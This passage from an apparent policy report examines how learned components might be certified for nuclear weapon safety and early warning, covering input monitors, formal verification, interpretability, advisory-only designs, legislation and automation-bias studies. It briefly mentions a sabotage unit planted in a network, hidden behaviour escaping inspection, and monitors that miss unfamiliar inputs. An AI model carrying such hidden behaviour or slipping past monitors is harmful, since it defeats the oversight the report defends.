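The remaining method is to train several networks from different random starting points and reject any input on which they disagree. Training should make the networks agree on familiar inputs but leave them free to differ on others. As with majority voting, they may still agree on a wrong answer. Li and colleagues tested a related technique that keeps a range of plausible values for the network's final weights. As they added familiar training data, the range narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching that of a single network. The researchers expect groups of networks to have the same problem.

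Developers can also train a network on examples of unfamiliar inputs, labelled "none of the above". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the unfamiliar examples. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

These failure rates come from benchmarks and would not apply directly to eight voltage and temperature readings. With so few inputs, a monitor could compare the raw readings with past ones without using the network's features. Whether it would catch every important departure is partly a mathematical question.

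### What familiar examples can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied algorithms that train only on familiar examples. In the simplest case, a detector's error is

(1 − α) × (share of familiar inputs rejected) + α × (share of unfamiliar inputs accepted)

where α is the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in use. Detection is learnable if, given enough examples, the algorithm comes as close as anyone likes to the lowest possible error. It has to do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in some stated collection.

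When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, an algorithm trained only on familiar examples cannot reliably learn the best detector. Suppose a tenth of familiar inputs and a tenth of unfamiliar ones look exactly alike, and the rest are easy to tell apart. The best detector accepts the lookalikes if 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and rejects them if 99% are, with an error of 0.1% in either case. The algorithm cannot tell which case it faces, because examples that are all familiar contain no information about the share of unfamiliar inputs. If it settles on accepting the lookalikes, its error in the second case will be 9.9%, however many familiar examples it receives.

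Fang and colleagues therefore prove that no algorithm can learn detection for all possible combinations. Even when overlapping combinations are excluded, standard neural networks can learn detection for all the rest only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital sensors meet that condition automatically, but this has limited value because the number of possible inputs can be very large. Eight 12-bit readings together can take about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations of values. An algorithm that assumes nothing about how inputs relate to one another has to learn about each one separately, and in the worst case it would need more examples than there are possible inputs.

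Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable under suitable conditions when every unfamiliar input lies at least a fixed distance from all the familiar ones. A longer treatment, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the theory to the ranking score that most benchmarks use, and again concludes that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

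Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic. They prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, but that a fixed gap between them is, as is a certain smoothness in how the inputs are distributed. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. A certifier would want that number before agreeing to a test plan.

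The safing network's readings all lie between 0 and 1, so its region is limited. Suppose engineers can justify a gap of 0.1. They could divide each reading's range into 29 bands, creating boxes in which any two points are less than 0.1 apart. The monitor would accept an input only if its box contained a training example. It would therefore never accept an unfamiliar input, but it could reject familiar ones from boxes that the recordings had missed. There are 29⁸ boxes, about 500 billion, though real readings should occupy a tiny fraction of them. The monitor would be a short conventional program with a list of boxes, which reviewers could read and trace in the usual way.

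The remaining difficulty is justifying the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A broken wire that drops a voltage to zero may well produce readings far from anything normal. An ageing sensor that drifts a little each month moves away from familiar readings gradually, so there is no gap. An enemy who builds a decoy to look like a familiar object is trying to make unfamiliar inputs overlap with familiar ones. A certifier should therefore ask which kinds of unfamiliar input a monitor covers and why those inputs will stay far from familiar ones. A claim that the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs in general has no mathematical support.

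### How good a monitor has to be

Without a justified gap, testers have to measure how often the monitor misses. In an invented case, one input in 1,000 lies outside the operating domain, the network gives a wrong answer on 30% of those inputs, and the monitor misses 5% of them. The rate of wrong answers that get through is

0.001 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. A limit of one in a million would require a miss rate of about 0.33%. Since 95% confidence takes roughly 3/p failure-free trials, testers would need about 900 representative unfamiliar cases without a miss. With the 60% miss rate that Li and colleagues found for confidence methods, 18 wrong answers in 100,000 would get through.

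Nine hundred cases is far fewer than the 3 million trials needed to test the network directly against the same limit. But the calculation assumes the network does no worse on inputs the monitor misses than on those it catches. This may be false, particularly if the monitor relies on the network's own features or confidence. War could also change the proportion of unfamiliar inputs.

| Assumption | Wrong answers that get through | Miss rate needed for 1 in a million | Unfamiliar cases needed |
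|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.5 in 100,000 | 0.33% | 900 |
| The network is wrong on every missed input | 5 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| One input in ten is outside the domain | 1.5 in 1,000 | 0.0033% | 90,000 |

None of these figures includes the network's ordinary mistakes inside the domain, which would use up part of the same limit.

The harder requirement is that the test cases be representative. Testers can easily invent 900 strange inputs, but the result then applies only to the kinds of inputs they thought of. Collecting natural cases would mean sorting through about 900,000 ordinary inputs and recognising the unfamiliar ones without relying on the monitor under test. A Soviet test team in 1982 could have assembled 900 difficult combinations of cloud and sunlight and still left out the one that caused the false missile alarm in 1983.

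### What to do with a rejected input

Sending nothing is the safe response for a network that could generate a prearm command, but not for the safing network.

If the computer sent a safing command after every rejection, the weapon would hardly ever be available. A monitor that rejects 5% of familiar inputs, as in the tests by Li and colleagues, would cause 4,320 unnecessary commands a day if the network checked the equipment once a second. Waiting for several rejections in a row would reduce that number but delay the response to a real fault.

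Handing rejected inputs to the conventional threshold checks is more workable, but the system is then only as safe on those inputs as it would have been without a network.

Early warning has no safe default, because a real attack would probably differ from any network's training data. A monitor that discarded unfamiliar inputs might discard the attack, and one that treated them as attacks could have raised the false alarm of 1983. The monitor needs a separate "cannot tell" output that triggers a check by some other means.

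The Soviet Union seems to have adopted such a check. In 1984 it apparently began to keep a satellite over the eastern Atlantic, viewing the American missile fields from a very different angle. According to Forden and colleagues, at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections. The geometry guaranteed this, but nothing would guarantee that at least one of two networks analysing the same image would be free of error. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, were mainly concerned with cyberattacks, but they too recommend that nuclear surveillance use redundant sensors and rely on different physical phenomena. They also advise against using machine learning in nuclear surveillance at all.

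A second check can use up warning time. Soviet ground radars gave up to 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30. Waiting for the radars whenever a satellite image was rejected as doubtful would lose all of that extra time.

An enemy could also jam or dazzle a sensor until the monitor rejected every input. The system would then rely on the fallback alone for as long as the interference lasted, possibly during a war. The fallback would therefore have to be good enough to certify on its own.

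## Analysing the network itself in place of its source code

Testers and monitor designers can work without knowing how a network reaches its output. Reviewers of conventional code look inside the program, and its structure lets them rule out huge numbers of inputs at once. Two fields of research offer something similar for neural networks. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network has stated properties, while interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms what it computes. Neither field grew out of nuclear surety, and no published surety criterion uses them. A developer could instead replace the network with something people can read.

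### Proving a property over a region

To verify a network, someone first writes a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether, for a network f,

for every input x, if P(x) is true then Q(f(x)) is true

A program called a verifier searches for an input that meets P but breaks Q. It may find such a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

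A network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, which the safing network also uses, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement, although no input breaks it. It is loose because the calculation treats the two units as unrelated. For y to reach 2, x₁ would have to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

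Splitting the problem into cases gives a tighter bound. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit outputs zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first unit outputs zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1, and the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. If the limit had been 0.9, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would have been a counterexample.

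Splitting can produce too many cases to check. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Verifiers can often avoid most of the splitting by using better bounds. In the example, let d = x₁ − x₂. When d is between −1 and 1, ReLU(d) is at most (1 + d)/2 and ReLU(−d) is at most (1 − d)/2. Adding these linear bounds cancels d and gives an upper bound of exactly 1 on the sum, without splitting into cases. Such bounds are usually looser in larger networks, so the verifier splits the problem wherever they are too loose and tries again. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best current tools use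 this method and run on graphics processors.

The safing network has only 16 units, so there are at most 65,536 on-off combinations. At a thousand a second, a computer could check them all in about a minute. Checking them would close the gap in tracing the 32-volt requirement, because a verifier could prove that the score is above zero whenever that voltage exceeds 32, regardless of the other seven readings. The verifier could also detect the planted unit from the sabotage example, if somebody had it check whether the command always goes out when all eight readings are very high.

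### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known networks in this field come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units. They take in the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and output either an all-clear or advice to turn.

Before 2017, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues extended a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities so that it could postpone choosing whether each unit was "on" or "off". Many of the choices did not matter, which made the search at least ten times smaller. Katz and colleagues proved that the networks always report a clear path when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course.

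These are real safety properties that an engineer with no knowledge of neural networks can understand. They could be specified because the networks have only five inputs, each describing something physical about the two aircraft. Weapon equipment with a few voltage and temperature sensors is similar.

The original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The verification competition now allows about two minutes for each one. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. An engineer would have to decide whether each counterexample is a fault in the network or a badly chosen property.

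The organisers also posed 50 new questions about whether the same networks are monotonic, which roughly means that changing an input in one direction never moves the output the wrong way. Several tools found a violation in every case. The organisers had not yet published a description of the questions, so it is hard to tell how serious the violations are. But they show that a network can have many proven properties and still lack another that an engineer might take for granted.

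### What verifiers can prove now

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 25 sets of questions. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets, and the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The sets below show the range, with the results of the best tool on each:

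| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | A system that starts safe stays safe | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice in stated situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Stable, monotonic or within an expected range | 45 | 17 | 0 |
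| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same answer after small changes to the image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to one or more pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tools proved all 18 properties of the largest network but none for the traffic signs. The drone controller is closest in size to the safing network, yet only two tools settled all 80 questions about it, and no other tool settled more than nine. The size of the input region matters a great deal. A question about a few pixels in one photograph covers a tiny region, whereas a question about the drone controller may cover every state the drone could be in.

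The safety certificates are closest to what a surety reviewer wants, because the property has to hold everywhere in a bounded space, not just near some examples. But the proof depends on a description of how the controlled system behaves. In the drone questions, that description is itself a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so a proof applies to the approximation.

Larger perception networks remain difficult to verify even when developers train them to make verification easier. The competition included 60 questions about six such image classifiers, chosen to range from easy to very hard, and the winner settled 38. In earlier tests on small colour photographs, one of these classifiers classified 83.5% correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66% that the right answer would survive a brightness change of less than 1%. This is a respectable research result,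 but it falls far short of any surety limit.

### Checking the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and can be wrong. In the main track, the organisers marked at least one answer from eight of the 13 tools as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and another tool had 94. Some errors, such as writing out a counterexample badly, were harmless to safety, but a false proof is dangerous.

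False proofs can be hard to notice. One tool reported proofs for all 200 questions about a pair of image networks, while the overall winner reported 123. All 200 may be correct, but the designers of that set had removed most of the questions with counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have done very well. To expose false proofs, other sets include questions with known answers, some of which have counterexamples planted where ordinary searches rarely find them.

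The Air Force asks for mature software tools from reputable suppliers. The second-placed verifier's developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. It gave no incorrect answers in the main track, but a certifier might reasonably hesitate to rely on it. A better solution is for the verifier to write out its proof, so that a much smaller program can check each step. Reviewers could read the small program in the usual way and would not have to trust the verifier. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

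Most verifiers use exact arithmetic, but a weapon computer rounds every intermediate result. If the exact score is barely above zero, the computed score may fall below zero, and the safing command will not go out. Engineers can allow for this by proving that the score exceeds zero by more than the largest possible rounding error on the weapon's processor.

### A missile launch has no formula

Deciding what to prove about a network is the harder problem. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls this one of the hardest problems in the field and the least discussed.

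Nobody can write "this image shows a missile launch" as a condition on pixels. Any grid of pixel values is technically an image, but *CAMUS* (2019) points out that few such grids make sense and that nobody can describe which ones do. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) argues that specifying the inputs by hand is no easier than programming the whole task.

Researchers therefore mostly prove local robustness instead, as *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) observes. They take an image that a person has already labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same if every pixel changes slightly. This is useful because networks sometimes change their answer after a change that no person would notice. But even rotating the image can take it outside the proven region. A warning network might be locally robust for every image in its archive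 and still report a launch when shown the sunlit clouds of 1983, because that image would not have been a slight alteration of any in the archive.

One way around the difficulty is to include a simulator in the property. *CAMUS* proposes this for pedestrians. If the simulator draws each pedestrian in a known way, a verifier can check whether the network avoids all of them. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a trained image generator instead. In a version used in the competition, two numbers give an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, two more represent changes in the surroundings, and a generator turns all four into a camera view. The verifier can then cover every position in a range, which no set of test images could do. But the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so it has the same weakness as a simulated trial.

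*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* proposes defining a class of inputs by the pattern of units they switch on and off inside the network. This lets verifiers cover much larger regions of inputs. The problem for certification is that the definition comes from the network under review. If the network has learned to confuse bright clouds with missiles, the pattern may contain the same confusion.

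The safing network has a milder form of this problem. Engineers can state some requirements, such as the 32-volt limit, and a verifier can prove whether the network always meets them, but a conventional threshold check could enforce those requirements anyway. If engineers cannot describe a fault, they cannot write a requirement for the verifier to check.

Prohibitions are easier to state. If a network helped to generate a prearm command, a verifier could check that the network never does so unless both crew members consent. But two lines of ordinary code after the network could block the command whenever consent was missing, and a reviewer could read them in a minute. Verification is more useful for prohibitions that involve many readings at once, where the equivalent code would be long.

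### What interpretability research can recover

Interpretability researchers start without a stated property and try to find out what the network does. This is closer to the search for unauthorised functions in an NSCCA. Most recent work is on mechanistic interpretability, which explains the network's behaviour through its internal calculations. Researchers look for "features", internal patterns that stand for a recognisable concept, and "circuits", parts of the network that carry out a recognisable procedure.

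*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes successful work on how toy models add whole numbers and how language models identify whom a sentence refers to. Researchers have also extracted features from models with billions of parameters. But *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

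Researchers studying large language models often analyse a substitute for the model. They train a second network to imitate one of the model's layers using only a few active features at a time, then label each feature according to the inputs that activate it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests how reliable such substitutes are when the wording of a sentence changes. In one example, the features suggested that a sentence was about growing a pathogen, but after a small change of wording they suggested it was about workplace culture.

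Researchers compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence, in five families of language model. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, roughly 8 to 16 of the 20 stayed the same in the worst-affected layer, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the figure fell to between 2 and 11. Some of this instability comes from the language models themselves. In one model, replacing a single word with a synonym changed the predicted next word 21% of the time.

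Ladner and Althoff also used formal verification to prove a limit on how far the stand-in can differ from the layer it imitates. They retrained one stand-in to lower this limit, which fell by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a change of wording, and their verifier cannot yet handle a whole language model.

A surety reviewer would see a problem with a stand-in because it matches the model only approximately, whereas an NSCCA ends by matching the reviewed source to the delivered file bit for bit. The safing network is small enough to study without a stand-in, but any explanation of it would still have to be the right one. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims about circuits. The checks include whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, whether the behaviour fails without it,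 and whether repeating the search from a different random start finds the same circuit. A toy example passed most of the checks but failed those on repeating the search, so the reported circuit may be one of several that explain the behaviour equally well.

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Interpretability is most useful to a certifier for finding suspicious behaviour to check. If researchers find a unit that responds to something odd, the verification team can write a property about that unit and try to prove or refute the property. Failing to find anything odd is much weaker evidence, because hidden behaviour in a network may escape every kind of inspection now available.

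### Replacing the network with something readable

A developer with a small network may be able to use it to design a conventional program, and then certify the program. For example, the casting network's three trained numbers amount to one rule, "reject if the largest void is wider than 1 mm". Anyone who reads that rule will notice that it ignores the number of voids.

A lookup table is one possible substitute. If the developer divides each of the safing network's eight readings into ten bands and stores one answer for each combination, the table has 100 million entries and fits in 12.5 megabytes. That is too many for a person to read, but all inputs in the same bands get the same answer, so a short program checking a million entries a second could test the whole table against a stated requirement in under two minutes. The Air Force already accepts exhaustive testing as grounds for one exception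 in its software manual. The table is less precise than the network, because a limit of 32 volts works only if 32 volts is the edge of a band. A table copied from the network will also repeat the network's mistakes.

Another substitute for source code is a set of formulas equivalent to the network. The two-input network is equivalent to two rules: subtract x₂ from x₁ if x₁ is larger, and otherwise subtract x₁ from x₂. The safing network could need as many as 39,203 such rules. A reviewer reading one a minute for 40 hours a week would take about 16 weeks to read that many, and would still not know what most of the formulas should be.

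A shorter, approximate set would be easier to review. The competition tests this idea on the taxiing aircraft, using simple linear formulas to approximate the steering network. Each formula covers a range of positions and has a margin of error. Verifiers proved that the network stayed within the margin in 59 of 60 cases and found a counterexample in the other. Reviewers could therefore read the formulas and rely on the proof to connect them to the network, or the developer could install the formulas instead of the network. These proofs also depend on an image generator.

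Engineers can easily measure how much protection is lost by replacing the safing network with simpler rules. Suppose the network catches 980 of 1,000 recorded faults, and a set of 30 readable rules catches 965. If the network catches everything the rules catch, engineers can examine the 15 faults that only the network catches and perhaps write a few more rules. The finished program would contain no weights, so the existing clauses on tracing, coverage and intelligible code would apply to it normally. If engineers can't explain some of the 15, the sponsor at least knows how much protection the network adds and can decide whether that justifies requesting a deviation.

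This approach works best when the network has only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning. A small satellite image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and even with only two brightness levels per pixel, a lookup table would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries. Rules about individual pixels would not help either, because a missile can appear anywhere in the image.

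## Restricting learned components to advice

Designers can limit what a network's output can do, even when the network, such as one that reads satellite images, cannot be reduced to a short list of rules. In the most common version of this proposal, the network is advisory only. It informs a person and cannot itself start or pass on a critical signal. The person decides, and conventional software carries out the decision. Certifiers would review that software in the usual way and would not need to understand the network's weights.

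They would still need to know how well the person catches bad advice, because a wrong output is harmless only if somebody rejects it.

### Where the surety rules draw the line

The Department of the Air Force already separates advice from control in its software manual. A critical signal starts with "human intent", meaning an authorised person's action to engage a critical function, and ends when that function activates. The program office must trace each critical signal, list every component on its path and describe what each could do to the signal. The trace does not cover software that influences the person before they act.

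The clearest case is the exemption for aircraft mission planning software, which rests on the operator's act of entering the targeting data.

Suppose a learned planning tool works out a target's coordinates from an image and gets them wrong by two kilometres. An operator who types in those coordinates has performed the act that the exemption relies on, and the certified software, working correctly, would send the wrong coordinates to the weapon. A careful operator would compare them with a map first, but the exemption does not mention such a check, although other procedures may require one.

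Software that supplies navigation information normally needs an NSATE, but a separate provision lets the Air Force exempt it if the information is a "negating input", which can directly prevent a critical signal, particularly a launch or release signal, from going through. The weapon system must not also use the information to validate its navigation before enabling the fuze, and the program office should document its reasoning. The provision makes sense because a faulty negating input can keep a weapon from working but cannot set it off.

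A sponsor might argue by analogy with the provision that a network should be allowed if it can only veto a release. The analogy is imperfect because the provision covers only navigation data. A network that vetoed a legitimate order would also violate the "Always" requirement of the Always/Never problem.

Early-warning software is outside the manual's scope, so it needs no exemption. The manual applies to software that handles data to target, prearm, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe, and a missile warning comes before all of these steps. A network could wrongly report an attack and help persuade a president to order a launch even if every component covered by the software criteria worked correctly. Other organisations test warning systems, but a surety certificate for the weapon is not evidence that the warning was right.

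### Grading software by how much it controls

The Defense Department's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), does take information into account. It sorts software into five control categories, and the amount of review depends on the category and on how bad a failure could be. The last column shows the review required when a failure could be catastrophic:

| Control category | What the software does | Review for catastrophic failures |
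|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no chance for anyone to intervene safely | Requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The same, but without the code |
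| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act on it to avoid an accident | Requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | None |

The same warning network could belong in any of three categories. It resembles category 2 if an officer must pass on its alerts immediately under a fixed procedure. It could be category 3 if there are several independent sensors to check it against, or category 4 if it only suggests images for an analyst to examine.

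A sponsor has a reason to describe the operator's role generously, because a system with more documented safeguards gets less review. The categories are based on what the design allows operators to do, not how often they do it. Moving the network up to category 2 would add a code review, but reviewing a network's code reveals little.

### What the law requires of people

In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a clause of the defence authorisation act, the U.S. Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links the clause to an understanding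 that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024.

Congress did not define these terms or set a test for them. A president who authenticates a launch order has taken a positive human action, even if the only reason for the order was a network's mistaken warning. Section 1638 mentions only the execution of such decisions, but the policy in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as quoted by Common Dreams, was to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" them.

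The clause also favours AI in early warning, though its wording is narrow. Congress wrote that AI could strengthen the *security* of early-warning networks, which might only mean defending them against hackers. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, an announcement by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the clause, interprets it as allowing AI in early-warning capabilities themselves.

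Later legislation has mostly dealt with military AI in general. The act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. They highlight a steering committee through which senior Pentagon officials will develop policy, including on evaluation. The committee might eventually produce criteria that a surety office could use.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, would bar the Defense Department from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would instead prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate" a launch or detonation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

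The difference matters for message routing. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command proposes using AI to find the fastest and most secure route for a message from the national leadership to the forces. The committee's draft seems to allow this, because routing an order is not deciding to give it. Slotkin's bill might not, because delivering a launch order is arguably part of executing the launch. Under the existing surety rules, software that can neither interpret nor alter an encrypted order has no safety impact, although it could still delay or lose the order.

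Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closest to describing what human control involves. The bill would forbid the use of AI to select nuclear targets or execute a launch. For other high-consequence uses, AI could make recommendations but not replace accountable human judgement. The people responsible would need training in how the software fails, a way to refer doubtful outputs for further review, and the "practical ability" to override it. They would also need access to the basis for its recommendations to the extent technically feasible, which may be limited for a large network.

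None of these proposals had become law by late July 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House of Representatives passed its version of the defence act by 219 votes to 206, while a Senate vote to begin debate failed. The committee's draft leaves out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. It keeps the existing requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

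Officials make firmer promises about the final decision than about the advice behind it. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said at the conference TWZ covered that a human, the president, would always decide on nuclear use. Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, director of the NC3 Enterprise Center, told Inside Defense that algorithms would not make decisions or execute the nuclear mission. Neither promise would prevent software from choosing which options or warnings the president sees.

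Neuman argued for keeping a human in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and data may be corrupted but show no sign of it. That is a good reason for a check, but a person looking at the same data may not do any better.

### What an alert means

Even an accurate warning network will usually be wrong when it reports an attack, because attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way in a given hour is one in a million. The network detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one peaceful hour in 10,000. The chance that an alert is real is

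(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. False alarms arrive roughly every 14 months, and about 99 alerts in 100 are false.

The network's overall accuracy is a poor reason to believe it, though an officer could easily take it as one. The network gives the right answer in 9,999 hours out of 10,000, but nearly all of those answers are "no attack", and a system that always reported "no attack" would be right even more often.

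The meaning of an alert also depends on things the network may not know:

| Chance of attack before the alert | False-alarm rate | Chance that the alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |

In a serious crisis, the chance of attack might rise from one in a million to one in 1,000, making the same alert much more believable. But jamming or unusual military activity might also raise the false-alarm rate to one in 100, and most alerts would again be false. The officer has to estimate both numbers under pressure, with no earlier nuclear attack to base them on.

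For certification, the officer is effectively a second filter. If the system may pass on no more than one false alarm in a million peaceful hours, the officer must reject 99 of every 100 false alarms the network raises. Experiments suggest that this would be difficult.

### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, students with it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

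The largest experiment with a military theme is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, saw advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

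The study surveyed members of the public, so it is a poor guide to how often a warning officer would be misled. It is more useful as a caution that a short training course could make a sceptic trust the software too much.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had 558 participants identify targets in a simulated drone mission designed to make the decision feel serious. Participants then heard a robot agree or disagree at random. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their answers after hearing the robot were right only about half the time.

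Experts do better than novices, but not by enough. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the 40 main suggestions wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
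| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

If warning officers caught false alarms as often as the very experienced radiologists overcame wrong suggestions, the rate of uncaught false alarms would fall only from one in 10,000 to about one in 18,000. The two jobs are very different, and an officer who expects most alerts to be false may be much more sceptical. But a sponsor who wants to claim that officers would catch 99% of false alarms would have to provide evidence for that figure.

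Newer AI systems create a further difficulty because they can give fluent explanations for wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases, with advice from the language model GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. More recent models probably make fewer mistakes, but people would then have fewer reminders to check the advice.

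None of these experiments involved nuclear crews. Petrov overruled a warning system's high-confidence alert in 1983, but one success is weak evidence of how often others would do the same.

### Safeguards for the person deciding

An independent source of information is the most valuable safeguard, because it helps even if the officer tends to trust machines. In the peacetime example, suppose a radar that works on a different physical principle has the same 99% detection rate and false-alarm rate as the network. If both report an attack and their errors are independent, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1% to 99%.

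Now suppose the second source is another network analyzing the same satellite image, and it repeats half of the first one's false alarms. The chance of a real attack when both report one is then only about 2%. An officer who saw only that the two sources agreed could not tell whether they were independent. A criterion for advisory tools should therefore require the display to show which sensors each warning came from.

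The Air Force makes a similar distinction for navigation. It may waive the NSATE for navigation software when the weapon system combines at least two independent sources, such as radar and inertial navigation, that use different phenomena, but it says the software combining them would most likely need an NSCCA. If a warning system followed the same approach, a learned component could interpret one sensor's data, but conventional software would have to combine the results.

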